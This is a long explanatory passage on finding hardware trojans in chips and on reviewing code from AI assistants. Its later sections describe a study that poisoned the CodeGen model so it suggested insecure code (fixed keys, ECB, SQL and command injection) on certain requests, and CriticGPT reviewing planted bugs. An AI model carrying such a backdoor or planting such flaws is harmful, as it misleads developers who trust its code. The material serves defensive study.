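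Where the layout showed filler, the software searched for vias, small metal connections that appear as bright dots in logic cells. Where the layout showed a logic cell, the software compared its picture with that of another cell with the same label, such as NAND, and flagged the cell if the two looked different. The blue team therefore didn't need a known good chip for comparison.

Puschner and colleagues report these results:

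| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes (92.5%). The three it missed were among six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. With only six cases, the true detection rate for such changes could be well above or below 50%.

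The software raised 517 false alarms among 3,410,580 cells, or about one for every 6,600. An inspector would care more about how many of the flagged cells were real changes, which was 37 of 554, or one in 15. On the 28 nm chip, it was one in 52.

That list is still manageable. An inspector who spent a minute on each flagged cell would check all four chips in a little over nine hours, while looking at every cell for one second would take about 950 hours. But with a real delivery, the inspector wouldn't know whether any flagged cell was malicious and would have to clear all of them before accepting the chips.

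Some flagged cells would be hard to clear of suspicion. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row. The inspector can see why the software flagged such a cell, but can't check the cell itself unless somebody cleans the chip and photographs it again, or prepares another chip.

### Changing the plans instead of the silicon

The red team edited the layout files instead of the chips, because nobody could add cells to the chips after they were manufactured. Thorben Moos, who had designed the four chips and had them manufactured during his doctoral research, made the edits. To imitate an added cell, for example, he could mark a place as filler in the layout where the chip had a working cell.

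For the comparison itself, this seems a fair substitute. If a picture shows one type of cell and the label names another, the software has to detect the same mismatch whichever one was altered. The pictures also had real blur and dust.

The test is a less convincing imitation of real sabotage, because the changes were random and did nothing useful for an attacker. A working trojan may need several altered cells, and finding any one of them could expose it. If each replaced cell has a 50% chance of going undetected, as on the 28 nm chip, then all five cells in a five-cell trojan would go undetected only about 3% of the time, assuming independence. In this respect, the test may have been harder for the blue team than a real inspection. But a real saboteur would choose replacements that look like the originals, which would make the inspection harder.

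Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to find out how much a saboteur could gain from such a choice. They recorded where the vias lie in each type of cell, combining up to 50 examples to reduce the effect of blur and dirt in any one picture. Then they compared all pairs of types with the same width but different functions. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs had matching via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair on the 65 nm chip had a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1. Most of the lookalikes were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it.

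Puschner and colleagues had hoped that better pictures would solve the problem at 28 nm. They were partly right. With a new method based on via positions, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 of the original replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed. At 28 nm, the new method raised 91 false alarms for replaced cells, down from 343 with the old one. At 65 nm, however, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the new method misclassified bright spots in the pictures as vias.

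But when they tested swaps between the five pairs of lookalike cells at 28 nm, the new method missed a very high share of them. A sharper picture of the same layer may not help if the cells barely differ there. They also showed on paper that swapping just two cells at 28 nm could disable a processor's check on which programs may use protected functions. The calculation for five altered cells gives no assurance against a trojan that needs only two, both nearly invisible.

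A designer can remove most of this opportunity. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine types of cell that made up the five pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, and its speed and power use worsened by less than 0.05%. A saboteur at the foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but the design would no longer contain a lookalike for it to replace. The company has to exclude these cells before it approves the layout, so the people who check the chips need a say in the design.

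### Changes that leave the shapes alone

The method also assumes that a malicious change is visible. Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. In 2013 Becker and colleagues proposed a trojan that changes only the dopants in existing transistors and leaves every wire and visible outline unchanged. They claimed it would resist most detection methods, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with a known good chip.

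They applied the idea to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered version could depend on as few as 32 unpredictable bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, and still pass a standard set of statistical tests. A computer can search through that many possibilities, although there are far more than the 32,768 in Debian's damaged OpenSSL.

Less than a year after the claim of invisibility, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that a scanning electron microscope can distinguish the relevant kinds of doping. They tested a chip that used the same principle to protect its design from copying, rather than to hide a trojan. To see the difference, they had to photograph the layer with the contacts to the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many pictures as a layer of metal wiring. If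 the metal layer took two days, for instance, the contact layer could take a month.

So these trojans can be found, but finding them is expensive. Dorschel and colleagues left uniformly good pictures of this kind across a whole chip out of their study because they expected them to be costly and difficult to get. Most buyers would probably make the same choice, and a saboteur could rely on them to do so.

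### What a microscope inspection costs

Even ordinary imaging is slow. The inspected area of the 28 nm chip, just under one square millimetre, took about 36 hours to photograph. At that pace, a chip of 100 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for about five months. An inspector could use several microscopes, or examine only the most sensitive part of the chip and risk missing a trojan elsewhere.

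The inspection also destroys the chip, so the company can only use chips it hasn't checked. As with the 3D-printed brackets, this matters little if the change is in the file, but much more if somebody swapped a few chips during shipping. If 1% of a delivery is altered, a random sample of ten chips will include an altered one less than 10% of the time.

Less destructive methods exist, but Dorschel and colleagues point out that X-ray imaging at the necessary resolution has so far needed a particle accelerator, and that infrared images show less detail.

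### Comparing power use and timing

Inspectors can also leave the chip intact and compare its power use and signal delays with those of a known good chip. Every gate draws some current and takes some time to switch, so an added trojan may change these measurements even before anything triggers it.

Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, trained a model on power measurements from a circuit without a trojan. The model learned to predict each measurement from the 50 before it, so large prediction errors suggest that the circuit differs from the one it learned. To test how small a change the model could detect, they added random noise to clean measurements as a stand-in for a dormant trojan. Accuracy was 92.2% with noise at 5% of peak power, 80.2% at 3%, and 55.7% at 1%, which is not much better than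 guessing if half the measurements were clean. A real trojan would probably produce a more regular pattern than random noise, so it could be easier or harder to find.

In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) instead looked for regular patterns in the power use of encryption circuits with eight known trojans. They correctly classified 89.56% of measurements when the trojans were dormant. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% for a trojan that slightly changes leakage current to 100% for one with a part that keeps switching while the trojan is dormant.

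These conditions made detection easier than it would be in a real inspection. The researchers trained a separate model for each trojan on other measurements of that same trojan, whereas an inspector usually has no examples of the trojan to learn from. Xiao and colleagues found that a similar advantage raised the scores of netlist detectors. The circuits also ran on FPGAs, chips that users can configure after manufacture, and the data for each trojan came from a single FPGA. A real inspector has to compare different chips, which always vary slightly in power use. When Senevirathne and Rezaei simulated strong variation of this kind, accuracy for dormant trojans fell to about 80%.

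Timing comparisons have much the same difficulty. A few extra gates may delay a signal by less than the normal difference between two unaltered chips, so inspectors first need many measurements to establish the normal range.

Somebody also has to supply the known good chip, and none exists if the foundry put the trojan into every chip it made. Inspectors could get around this by measuring a few chips, destroying them to compare them with the layout under a microscope, and keeping the measurements of those that match. The company would still pay for the microscope work, but could use the measurements to check every other chip in the delivery.

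*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference chip and instead looks for unusual groups in a chip's electromagnetic emissions. For four trojans, the paper reports a clear separation between circuits without a trojan and circuits whose trojan was active. However, an inspector who doesn't know the trigger might never see the active state.

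### Layouts with no room to spare

Because finding a trojan in a finished chip is laborious, designers have tried to leave no space for one in the layout. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested this approach in a contest using a 7 nm design, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Four blue teams with 23 designers hardened the layouts of six encryption circuits, mostly by packing them more tightly. A red team of three specialists played dishonest foundry engineers and tried to insert 36 different trojans. Both sides worked only with layouts, not manufactured chips.

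The red team's most forceful method got every trojan into every final layout despite the defences, but it usually broke some manufacturing or timing rule. Such violations matter because the foundry might be unable to make the chip or might notice that something was wrong. The three best teams' layouts gave 108 combinations of trojan and layout, and the red team's automatic methods achieved an insertion without any violation in only one of them during the contest. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that manual repairs could have raised this to about 45% of the attempts.

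After the contest the red team improved its methods, and the estimate rose to 84%. The winning team's layouts, which had been the hardest to attack, showed the largest drop in violations. The blue teams had no chance to respond to the improved methods, so 84% shouldn't be taken as the normal success rate. During the contest, the organisers had frozen the red team's methods while the blue teams kept improving. The 45% is therefore better read as the result when the defenders move last, and the 84% as the result when the attackers do. In practice the attackers usually move last, since a company can't revise its layout after sending it to the foundry.

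The organisers also gave the red team the timing limits and a list of the parts that held sensitive data, which a real attacker might have to work out from the layout. But each of the red team's automatic insertions took only tens of minutes, so an employee could try one without much time away from other work.

An attacker who gets a trojan into the layout must also keep it from being found in the finished chip. The contest trojans added up to 0.5% more cells, or as many as 50 in a circuit of 10,000. Puschner's blue team found all 16 added cells on its four chips, so 50 would be hard to hide from a similar inspection. Tight packing may help the inspector, because the red team's most forceful method could move existing cells to make room, leaving more differences to find. Inspection may not work as well at 7 nm, since Knechtel and colleagues note that it gets harder as the parts shrink.

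### When the approved layout contains the flaw

These comparisons can reveal only departures from the plans. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was sound, as did Dorschel and colleagues. But an employee could hide a trojan in the source description before the company approves the design. The design software would turn it into gates and wires along with everything else, and an honest foundry would build them as drawn. Under the microscope, every cell would match its label. A reference chip made from the same layout would contain the same trojan, so the two chips' power use and timing would match too.

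## Chip designs with no trusted original

Chip companies often buy parts of their designs from other firms. Apple's A9 chip, for example, included a graphics circuit from Imagination Technologies. A dishonest supplier could hide a trojan in such a circuit, and the buyer would have no trusted version to compare it with. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) points out that the buyer has only a general specification to check the circuit against, and that this also comes from the supplier.

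A specification describes what a circuit should do, but rarely everything it must not do, so reviewers have no clear test for malice. *Defeating UCI*, by Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Nobody can tell whether a lone AND gate is malicious without knowing what it is for.

The buyer receives the design as a source description or a netlist, so unlike someone inspecting a finished chip, they can examine every gate without a microscope and run tests without using up any chips.

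### Why random tests miss the trigger

Suppose a trojan takes effect only when the circuit receives one particular 32-bit value. There are $2^{32}$ such values, or about 4.3 billion. A tester who tries a billion random values a second will need about 4 seconds on average to hit the right one. For a 64-bit value, the average is

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 585 \text{ years}.$$

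Each extra bit in a trojan's trigger doubles the time needed to find it by random testing. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit from Trust-Hub, a public collection of designs with known trojans. The circuit leaks its encryption key when it receives one specific 128-bit input. A random test has a $1/2^{128}$ chance of triggering the trojan, so the same tester would need about $10^{22}$ years.

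A billion tests a second is also optimistic for a design that hasn't been manufactured yet, because the buyer has to simulate it, and simulation is much slower than running a real chip. At 1,000 tests a second, even the 32-bit value would take about 50 days. Slow simulation also makes time-based triggers harder to detect. A trojan that waits for $2^{40}$ clock cycles would activate after about 18 minutes in a finished chip running at a billion cycles a second, but a simulator running 1,000 cycles a second would take about 35 years to reach that point.

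### Looking for logic that hardly ever matters

A very rare trigger can leave a trace in the design, because the gates that detect it have almost no influence on anything else. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes FANCI, a tool that looks for such gates. Researchers at Columbia University had introduced it the year before. FANCI uses static analysis, so it examines the design without running it.

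Its main measure is the control value of an input, the share of cases in which changing that input changes the output. Take a comparator that reads four bits and outputs 1 only if they are 1011. To calculate the control value of the first bit, go through the eight possible combinations of the other three. If they are 011, changing the first bit changes the output. For the remaining seven combinations, the output is 0 whatever the first bit is. The control value is therefore 1/8, and the other three bits have the same value by the same reasoning. For a comparator that reads $n$ bits, each input has a control value of

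$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}.$$

With 32 bits, the control value is about one in 2.1 billion, compared with 1/2 for each input of a two-input AND gate.

Testing every case in a large circuit would take too long, so FANCI tries only a fixed number of them. If it tried 10,000 random cases on the 32-bit comparator, it would almost certainly find no effect from a given input and would estimate the control value as 0. That estimate would be slightly too low, but FANCI only has to distinguish a tiny control value from an ordinary one. It then combines the values for each wire, for instance by averaging them, and also checks how often the wire carries the same signal.

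FANCI doesn't use the buyer's tests, so a supplier can't get a trojan past it just by learning them. But it raises many false alarms, because sound designs also contain logic for rare events, such as unusual errors. In one Trust-Hub circuit with 70,162 gates, FANCI flagged 706, of which five belonged to the trojan, so an engineer would have to check about 141 flagged gates for each malicious one.

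### Detectors and the trojans that beat them

An earlier method, unused-circuit identification, did rely on tests. In *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) ran a processor design through its ordinary tests and flagged any logic that a plain wire could have replaced without changing the results.

Hicks and colleagues also had an unusual way of dealing with false alarms. Their system, BlueChip, removed all the flagged logic from the design, whether or not it was malicious. If the processor later needed a removed piece, software did the same work more slowly. A false alarm therefore slowed the processor somewhat, but nobody had to investigate it. BlueChip stopped all three attacks that the researchers tried, and the processor ran only slightly slower.

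A year later, two of the method's inventors helped to defeat it. With Sturton and with David Wagner, who had worked on Pvote, they put a backdoor into an open-source processor. The backdoor behaved exactly like one from the 2010 experiments, but unused-circuit identification did not flag it. Sturton and colleagues saw no easy fix. Tests never cover every case, so a detector that relies only on tests has an incomplete specification of what the circuit should do.

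FANCI avoids this weakness. In 2013 the Columbia researchers held a contest in which research groups from several continents, acting as red teams, tried to defeat it. The red teams could start from any design, and each submission contained exactly one backdoor. Backdoors that ordinary tests would probably miss earned more points. The Columbia researchers, as the blue team, had about three days for all the designs and spent about an hour on each one interpreting FANCI's results. Some designs came without source code or without a specification.

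FANCI caught every backdoor that was rarely active, including one triggered by a 66-bit code. A tester running a billion random tests a second would need more than 2,000 years to find that code. But FANCI missed most of the backdoors that were often active, which it isn't designed to find.

Waksman and colleagues argue that ordinary tests should catch active backdoors, and they recommend using such tests together with FANCI. This makes sense, but a test catches an active backdoor only if it checks whatever the backdoor changes. Two of the backdoors that got past FANCI depended on the reset signal and the clock, which they say testers may neglect. In another design, a look at the netlist showed at once that somebody had tampered with it. It was hard to work out what the backdoor did, but a buyer who could go to another supplier would not need to know.

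The contest provides little evidence about false alarms, because every design contained a backdoor and the blue team knew it. FANCI's inventors ran it themselves, and other engineers might have interpreted its output less well.

In 2014, other researchers designed trojans that evaded both FANCI and VeriTrust, another detector from 2013. The contestants had also tried to beat FANCI, but their failure to hide a rarely active backdoor didn't show that it was impossible.

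Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ATTRITION*, found a similar problem with detectors for manufactured chips. These detectors feed a chip carefully chosen inputs, then check its outputs or take physical measurements such as power use. Five of the eight detectors studied had published success rates, ranging from 79.4% to 96.6%, but the developers of all eight had tested them on randomly placed trojans. ATTRITION, a program that learns by trial and error, produced trojans that evaded all eight. Its trojans evaded leading detectors that check outputs 47 times as often as randomly placed trojans did, and leading detectors that rely on physical measurements 211 times as often.

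These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing how many random trojans got through. If 2% did, 47 times as many would be 94%, but if 0.1% did, it would be less than 5%. The more important result is that none of the eight published evaluations had tested whether detectors could catch someone trying to avoid detection, which is their purpose.

Gohil and colleagues assumed that the saboteur works at the foundry and has to fit the trojan into someone else's layout. A malicious supplier who creates the design can use larger trojans with more complex triggers, according to Gaikwad and colleagues, because no trusted reference exists.

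On the other hand, the supplier must hand over the design before the buyer inspects it. The buyer therefore moves last, at least until the chip goes into production, and moving last was an advantage in the layout contest that Knechtel and colleagues described. The buyer can use a detector the supplier has never seen, or run a new detector on a design bought years ago.

### Fifty-four teams and 31 bugs

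Besides using trojan detectors, engineers read the design, simulate it and run general checking tools. Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019), in *HardFails*, tested how well these methods work in a contest called Hack@DAC. Together with engineers at Intel, they put security bugs into two open-source chip designs. They modelled many on published vulnerabilities and others on mistakes that hardware engineers had caught before production.

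Fifty-four teams took part, seven of them from industry. They knew the designs contained bugs, and they could use any method to find them. The organisers also told them what the chip was supposed to guarantee, for instance that an ordinary program could not gain extra privileges. The first round lasted two months and used the simpler design. The final lasted eight hours and used a more complex one, PULPissimo.

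Afterwards, Dessouky and colleagues tried two commercial tools for formal verification on PULPissimo. An engineer gives such a tool a property that the design should have, and the tool tries to prove mathematically that the property always holds. These are the combined results for the 31 known bugs in PULPissimo:

| | Formal tools found it | Formal tools missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams found it | 8 | 11 |
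| Teams missed it | 7 | 5 |

The teams found 19 of the 31 bugs, or 61%, but this overstates their success because ten of the bugs were already in the design before the contest and are listed only because participants reported them. Of the 21 bugs that the organisers inserted, the teams found ten, or 48%. According to the paper, one team also found two of the bugs counted here as missed, one of them inserted, by running programs that tried to read and write protected memory. Counting the inserted one would raise the figure for inserted bugs to 11 of 21.

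Most teams easily found two of the bugs. One left debugging circuits in use when they should not have been, and the other was a security setting with a slightly wrong name. Several teams said they looked at security-critical parts first, which probably explains why these two were easy. Even there, they overlooked two errors in a password checker that the formal tools caught. One error made it compare only 31 of the password's 32 bits, and surrounding bugs helped hide the other.

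Dessouky and colleagues emphasise that people struggle with bugs that involve more than one module, or building block, of the design. The teams found nine of the 16 bugs of this kind and ten of the 15 that involved a single module. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody found five of the inserted bugs:

- an encryption unit that did not work
- a weak hash function, a method of computing a short fingerprint of some data
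- an encryption key stored in unprotected memory
- a more secure processor core that nobody could switch on
- a signal that always reported certain connections as enabled

None of these sounds subtle once described, and a specific test would probably expose at least the first. But the reviewers had to think of running that test, and they had many other things to check.

The formal tools caught 15 of the 31 bugs under unusually favourable conditions. Dessouky and colleagues already knew about each bug and tried to write a property that would expose it. They succeeded for only 17 bugs, and the tools caught 15 of those, so most of the missed bugs were ones for which they had no suitable property. Reviewers who don't know the bugs would have to guess which properties to write.

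These bugs imitated honest mistakes. Nobody had disguised them or given them a rare trigger, and the designs were simpler than most commercial chips, so a supplier's trojan would probably be harder to find. However, a company about to spend millions on manufacturing a chip can give its reviewers much more time than the eight-hour limit allowed.

### Why high scores may not carry over to new trojans

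Many newer detectors use machine learning. They learn to tell trojans from normal circuitry using example circuits in which every wire is labeled "trojan" or "normal". Trust-Hub is a common source of examples, but it contains a limited number of trojans. Hu and colleagues add that many of these are easy to spot because they depend on a single trigger signal that hardly ever changes. Like Haider and colleagues, they warn that a detector may miss a new kind of trojan.

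The same trojan can look different in different circuits. Gaikwad and colleagues inserted a trojan with an eight-input trigger into a serial-port controller and a standard test circuit. The final trigger wire had a chance of about 2 in a million of carrying a 1 in the controller, and about 1 in a billion in the test circuit. A detector that had learned what counts as "rare" from one circuit could easily misjudge the other.

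The way developers test a detector can also raise its score. Gaikwad and colleagues criticise an earlier detector because its training data included the test designs with all the normal wires correctly labelled, which gave it most of the right answers in advance. Xiao and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem when they trained detectors on other versions of the circuit they were testing.

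Gaikwad and colleagues train their detector, VIPR, on the suspect design itself. They insert many known trojans, then label the trojans' wires as malicious and all the original wires as normal. If the supplier has hidden a trojan, its wires get the wrong label, but they expect a few wrong labels to make little difference among so many correct ones. They then combine suspicious wires into complete trojan circuits, which in the best case removes 92.85% of the false alarms.

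VIPR solves the problem of unfamiliar circuits, but only part of the problem of unfamiliar trojans. A program inserts the training trojans from a set of templates, and a saboteur can use a trojan that fits none of them. In that case, VIPR's only information about the real trojan is a label marking it as normal.

Language models can also look for trojans by reading the source description, much as they would review software. TrojanLoC, for example, uses one to find suspicious lines. Scores for such detectors need the same caution. As with the underhanded-code contests, the model's training data may also include the public examples and their explanations.

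Language models may also be easier to mislead than FANCI. FANCI ignores the names of wires, so a supplier can't hide a malicious wire from it by giving the wire a harmless name. Waksman and colleagues expect disguised code to still make the tool's results harder for people to interpret. A language model that reads names and comments could have the same difficulty.

False alarms could also be a problem, because real chip designs can easily approach 100,000 lines, according to Dessouky and colleagues. In a design that size, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the sound lines would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Before buying such a detector, a company should ask how many lines it flags in a large design with no trojan.

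Newly planted flaws are a fairer test than those in a public collection, and the Hack@DAC contest still provides them. In 2025, it gave teams a chip design with planted vulnerabilities and let them use any tool, according to DAC, the conference that hosts it.

### Proving that a design obeys a rule

Formal verification avoids much of the problem of rare triggers. An engineer might state, for example, that an ordinary program can never write to a certain protected register. A verification tool then checks that property for all possible inputs at once, so it doesn't have to find a 64-bit trigger by chance. If the design can violate the property, the tool produces an example. The example can reveal both the trigger and its effect, which would satisfy even Thomas and Francillon's strict definition of detection.

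Hu and colleagues use proofs to check suspicious logic. Their method first simulates the design and picks out small blocks whose output seldom or never changes. In the circuit with the 128-bit trigger, the version with the trojan contained 17 blocks that hardly ever switch. A proof tool then checks whether these blocks can ever behave differently and, if so, under what condition. On an FPGA, the engineer can then reconfigure the malicious blocks so that the trojan never activates. Hu and colleagues report that this worked on Trust-Hub trojans and on some newer ones. They did not look for trojans that are always active, which they expect routine tests to expose.

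A proof covers only the stated property. One common kind of property limits where information can go, for instance by preventing a secret key from reaching an outside connection. Hu and colleagues consider such properties effective against trojans that leak secrets or overwrite important memory, but less effective against trojans that stop the circuit from working. In the PULPissimo study, the tool that traces information flow found six of the 31 bugs, and the other formal tool also found all six.

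The right property can also be hard to state. An encryption circuit's output has to depend on the key, so a rule that the key must never affect the output would reject every correct circuit. The engineer has to specify exactly how the key may affect the output. If the specification is too strict, the tool raises false alarms, and if it is too loose, the tool may miss a trojan.

The standard tools that Dessouky and colleagues studied can't express some properties. In Ariane, another open-source processor, the researchers noticed that a forbidden memory access and an access to unused memory produce errors after different numbers of clock cycles. A program can measure the difference to learn how memory it isn't allowed to read is being used. The tools check where data goes but not how long it takes to get there, so someone would have to trace the timing by hand through at least seven modules.

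In other cases, the answer is outside the chip design. The encryption key in unprotected memory was one of the five bugs that nobody found. On a real chip, the firmware (the basic software that sets up the hardware) determines where the key is and who can read it, so a tool that examines only the circuit can't be used to determine whether the key is safe.

A design can also be too large to analyse whole. When Dessouky and colleagues tried to analyse all of PULPissimo at once, the tool ran out of memory and crashed. Engineers usually keep the modules that seem relevant to a property and simplify or leave out the rest. If they leave out the wrong module, the proof can succeed even though the complete design violates the property. A buyer checking someone else's design is especially likely to make this mistake, and may have to ask the supplier which modules matter.

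## Planted bugs in AI-written code: how developers and AI reviewers did

A developer who asks an AI assistant for code, much like a company that buys a circuit from a supplier, receives finished work with no trusted original to compare it with. In 2023, researchers in South Korea and the United States tested what developers do when an assistant's code contains deliberately planted weaknesses.

### Thirty developers and a poisoned assistant

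Coding assistants learn from large collections of public code. In an attack researchers call poisoning, someone adds insecure examples to such a collection, which can make the assistant suggest insecure code whenever a request contains a certain word but behave normally otherwise.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) began with a survey of 238 people, nearly 90% of them students. Almost all had used an AI coding tool. Only 12% said they often trusted code from tools that write a whole snippet from a description, and nobody always trusted it. Only three gave security as a reason for distrust, and 92% of those who answered a follow-up email did not know what a poisoning attack was.

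The researchers then poisoned CodeGen, a freely available model. This took about 28 hours on four graphics processors. They recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years of programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in security. Ten developers got a tool that wrote code snippets on request, ten got one that only suggested line completions as they typed, and ten got no assistant. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned or what the study was really about.

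There were three tasks:

- Encrypt social security numbers. The assistant suggested a key that looked random but never changed, and a weak encryption mode called ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks.
- Look up students in a database. The suggested code pasted the user's text straight into the database command, which allows SQL injection.
- Find the network address that belongs to a domain name. The suggested code passed the name to the operating system's command line, where an attacker could add commands of their own.

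Developers could also write vulnerable code without the assistant's help, so the table shows both how many developers accepted each planted weakness and how many ended up with vulnerable code for any reason. Each group had ten developers, but one in the group without an assistant failed the encryption task.

| Weakness | Accepted it from snippet tool | Accepted it from completion tool | Vulnerable, snippet tool | Vulnerable, completion tool | Vulnerable, no assistant |
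|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 9 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak mode | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Command injection | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Developers with the snippet tool accepted a planted weakness in 33 of 40 cases, and those with the completion tool in 13 of 40.

The last column matters as much as the first two. A saboteur would have gained nothing from the SQL suggestion, because nine of the ten developers without an assistant made the same kind of mistake. The tenth, whom the researchers credit with avoiding it, said this was an accident. The biggest difference was in the encryption mode, which eight of ten developers got wrong with the snippet tool and one of nine got wrong without it.

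Even that difference may not be entirely due to the poisoning, because no group used an unpoisoned assistant. Ordinary assistants also suggested insecure code at the time. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub's Copilot were vulnerable. The study shows that developers accept insecure suggestions, but it can't separate the effect of poisoning from that of using any assistant.

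### Why they accepted the code

In exit interviews, the developers with the snippet tool said they had mainly checked the logic of the suggested code. Most had typed a short request and skimmed the answer. Four were not confident that they understood the code, so they pasted it in and checked whether the output was right. The output was right because none of the planted weaknesses stops a program from working.

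The completion tool did less damage, but its users were not more careful. They tended to start by searching the internet for an example, and pasting in a complete one did not activate the tool. One user found a secure encryption mode but then ran into an unrelated error. While he was trying to fix it, the tool suggested ECB, and he accepted it without question. He also took the tool's fixed key because he didn't want to work out the right length himself.

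Security expertise helped little. None of the eight security specialists who had an assistant used a secure key. In the interviews, most of them were familiar with concerns such as SQL injection but not with secure cryptographic practices. Some had even sensed that the study involved security. They also said that they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available, and one said, "I'm so rushed to finish the solution". With four specialists per tool, the study can't show that they did worse than other developers, but they were clearly not immune. Gaps in their knowledge may explain the encryption mistakes, and the rush to finish may explain some of the others.

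Three developers in the snippet group resisted some of the suggestions. One wrote her own code for the last task because she had noticed earlier that seeing a suggestion first stopped her from considering other solutions. Another doubted the tool's reliability, though his worry was whether the code would work. The third tried to write secure code throughout, and for the domain-name task kept the suggested command but rejected any name that contained one of two special characters. The researchers counted the result as secure, but several other characters can also start a new command, so an attacker could probably still have injected one. In that case, eight of the ten programs would be vulnerable instead of seven.

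The experiment's artificial conditions probably raised the acceptance rate. The code was not part of the developers' real work, they received $12 for taking part, and no colleague or scanning tool would check the code afterwards. Apart from the random-looking key, the flaws were barely disguised textbook mistakes that a security scanner would probably flag.

CodeGen needed about two seconds to produce a few lines, which the developer then had to fit into the program. Current coding assistants can write an entire change across many files and run the code to check it. They may make fewer textbook mistakes, but they produce far more code than anybody will read closely. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would accept a flaw today. The developers' explanation, that they had checked whether the code worked, probably still applies.

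### Bugs with a written record

If people can't read all the code, another AI model could help them review it. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 it had trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) needed many bugs for training and testing, so they paid contractors to plant them.

A contractor inserted a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then explained the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing AI critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot.

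The written record makes reviews easier to score, because raters only have to decide whether a review describes the bug that the contractor planted. Without the record, if a reviewer commented that a function will fail on very long file names, somebody would have to work out whether this is true, whether it matters, and whether the reviewer overlooked something worse. In this study, the raters saw the record and rated from 1 to 7 whether each review described the planted bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the review.

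McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more on this question than on whether a review was complete or contained petty complaints. Critics they trained only on unaltered code did far worse, which they attribute to inconsistent ratings. The person who planted each bug described it straight away, so these descriptions should be more reliable than the explanations in the Obfuscated V Contest, four of which Wheeler found to be faulty.

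A record covers only the planted bug, however. Raters still had to judge for themselves whether a reviewer's other comments were right.

### People, critics and the two together

The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it and look things up. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

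This comparison could be unfair for several reasons. CriticGPT had been trained on this kind of bug, but ordinary ChatGPT had not, and it also beat the contractors. The contractors had selected bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have worked against the models. The researchers thought that better human reviewers surely exist. They attributed the contractors' results mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

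The models reported more nonexistent problems than people did. In one published example, CriticGPT made a useful comment alongside a less useful one. The program was supposed to open files only in the folder `/safedir`, but it checked only that the file's path started with those characters, so a path such as `/safedir_old/passwords` would also pass. CriticGPT flagged that a similarly named folder would get through, but it also listed the program's inability to write files as a problem, although nobody had asked for that feature.

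To test people and critics together, the researchers gave contractors a review drafted by CriticGPT and let them delete, edit or add comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems. People working alone caught the fewest bugs but invented fewer problems than the teams. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, which may explain why the teams had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT without catching more bugs.

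These team results come mostly from a second set of bugs, which were ChatGPT's own errors. Because a person had already caught them, these bugs are practically by definition easier for people to find than the planted ones. On this set, raters preferred the team's review to an unaided person's about 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's about 63% of the time.

The researchers also trained models to classify whether code had been tampered with. In the tenth of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. So a model can miss tampering when judging a program as a whole, yet find the bug when asked to write a review. The mammogram study found the reverse, as people sometimes correctly suspected a mass but could not say where it was. It is probably better to ask a model reviewer for specific problems than for a verdict.

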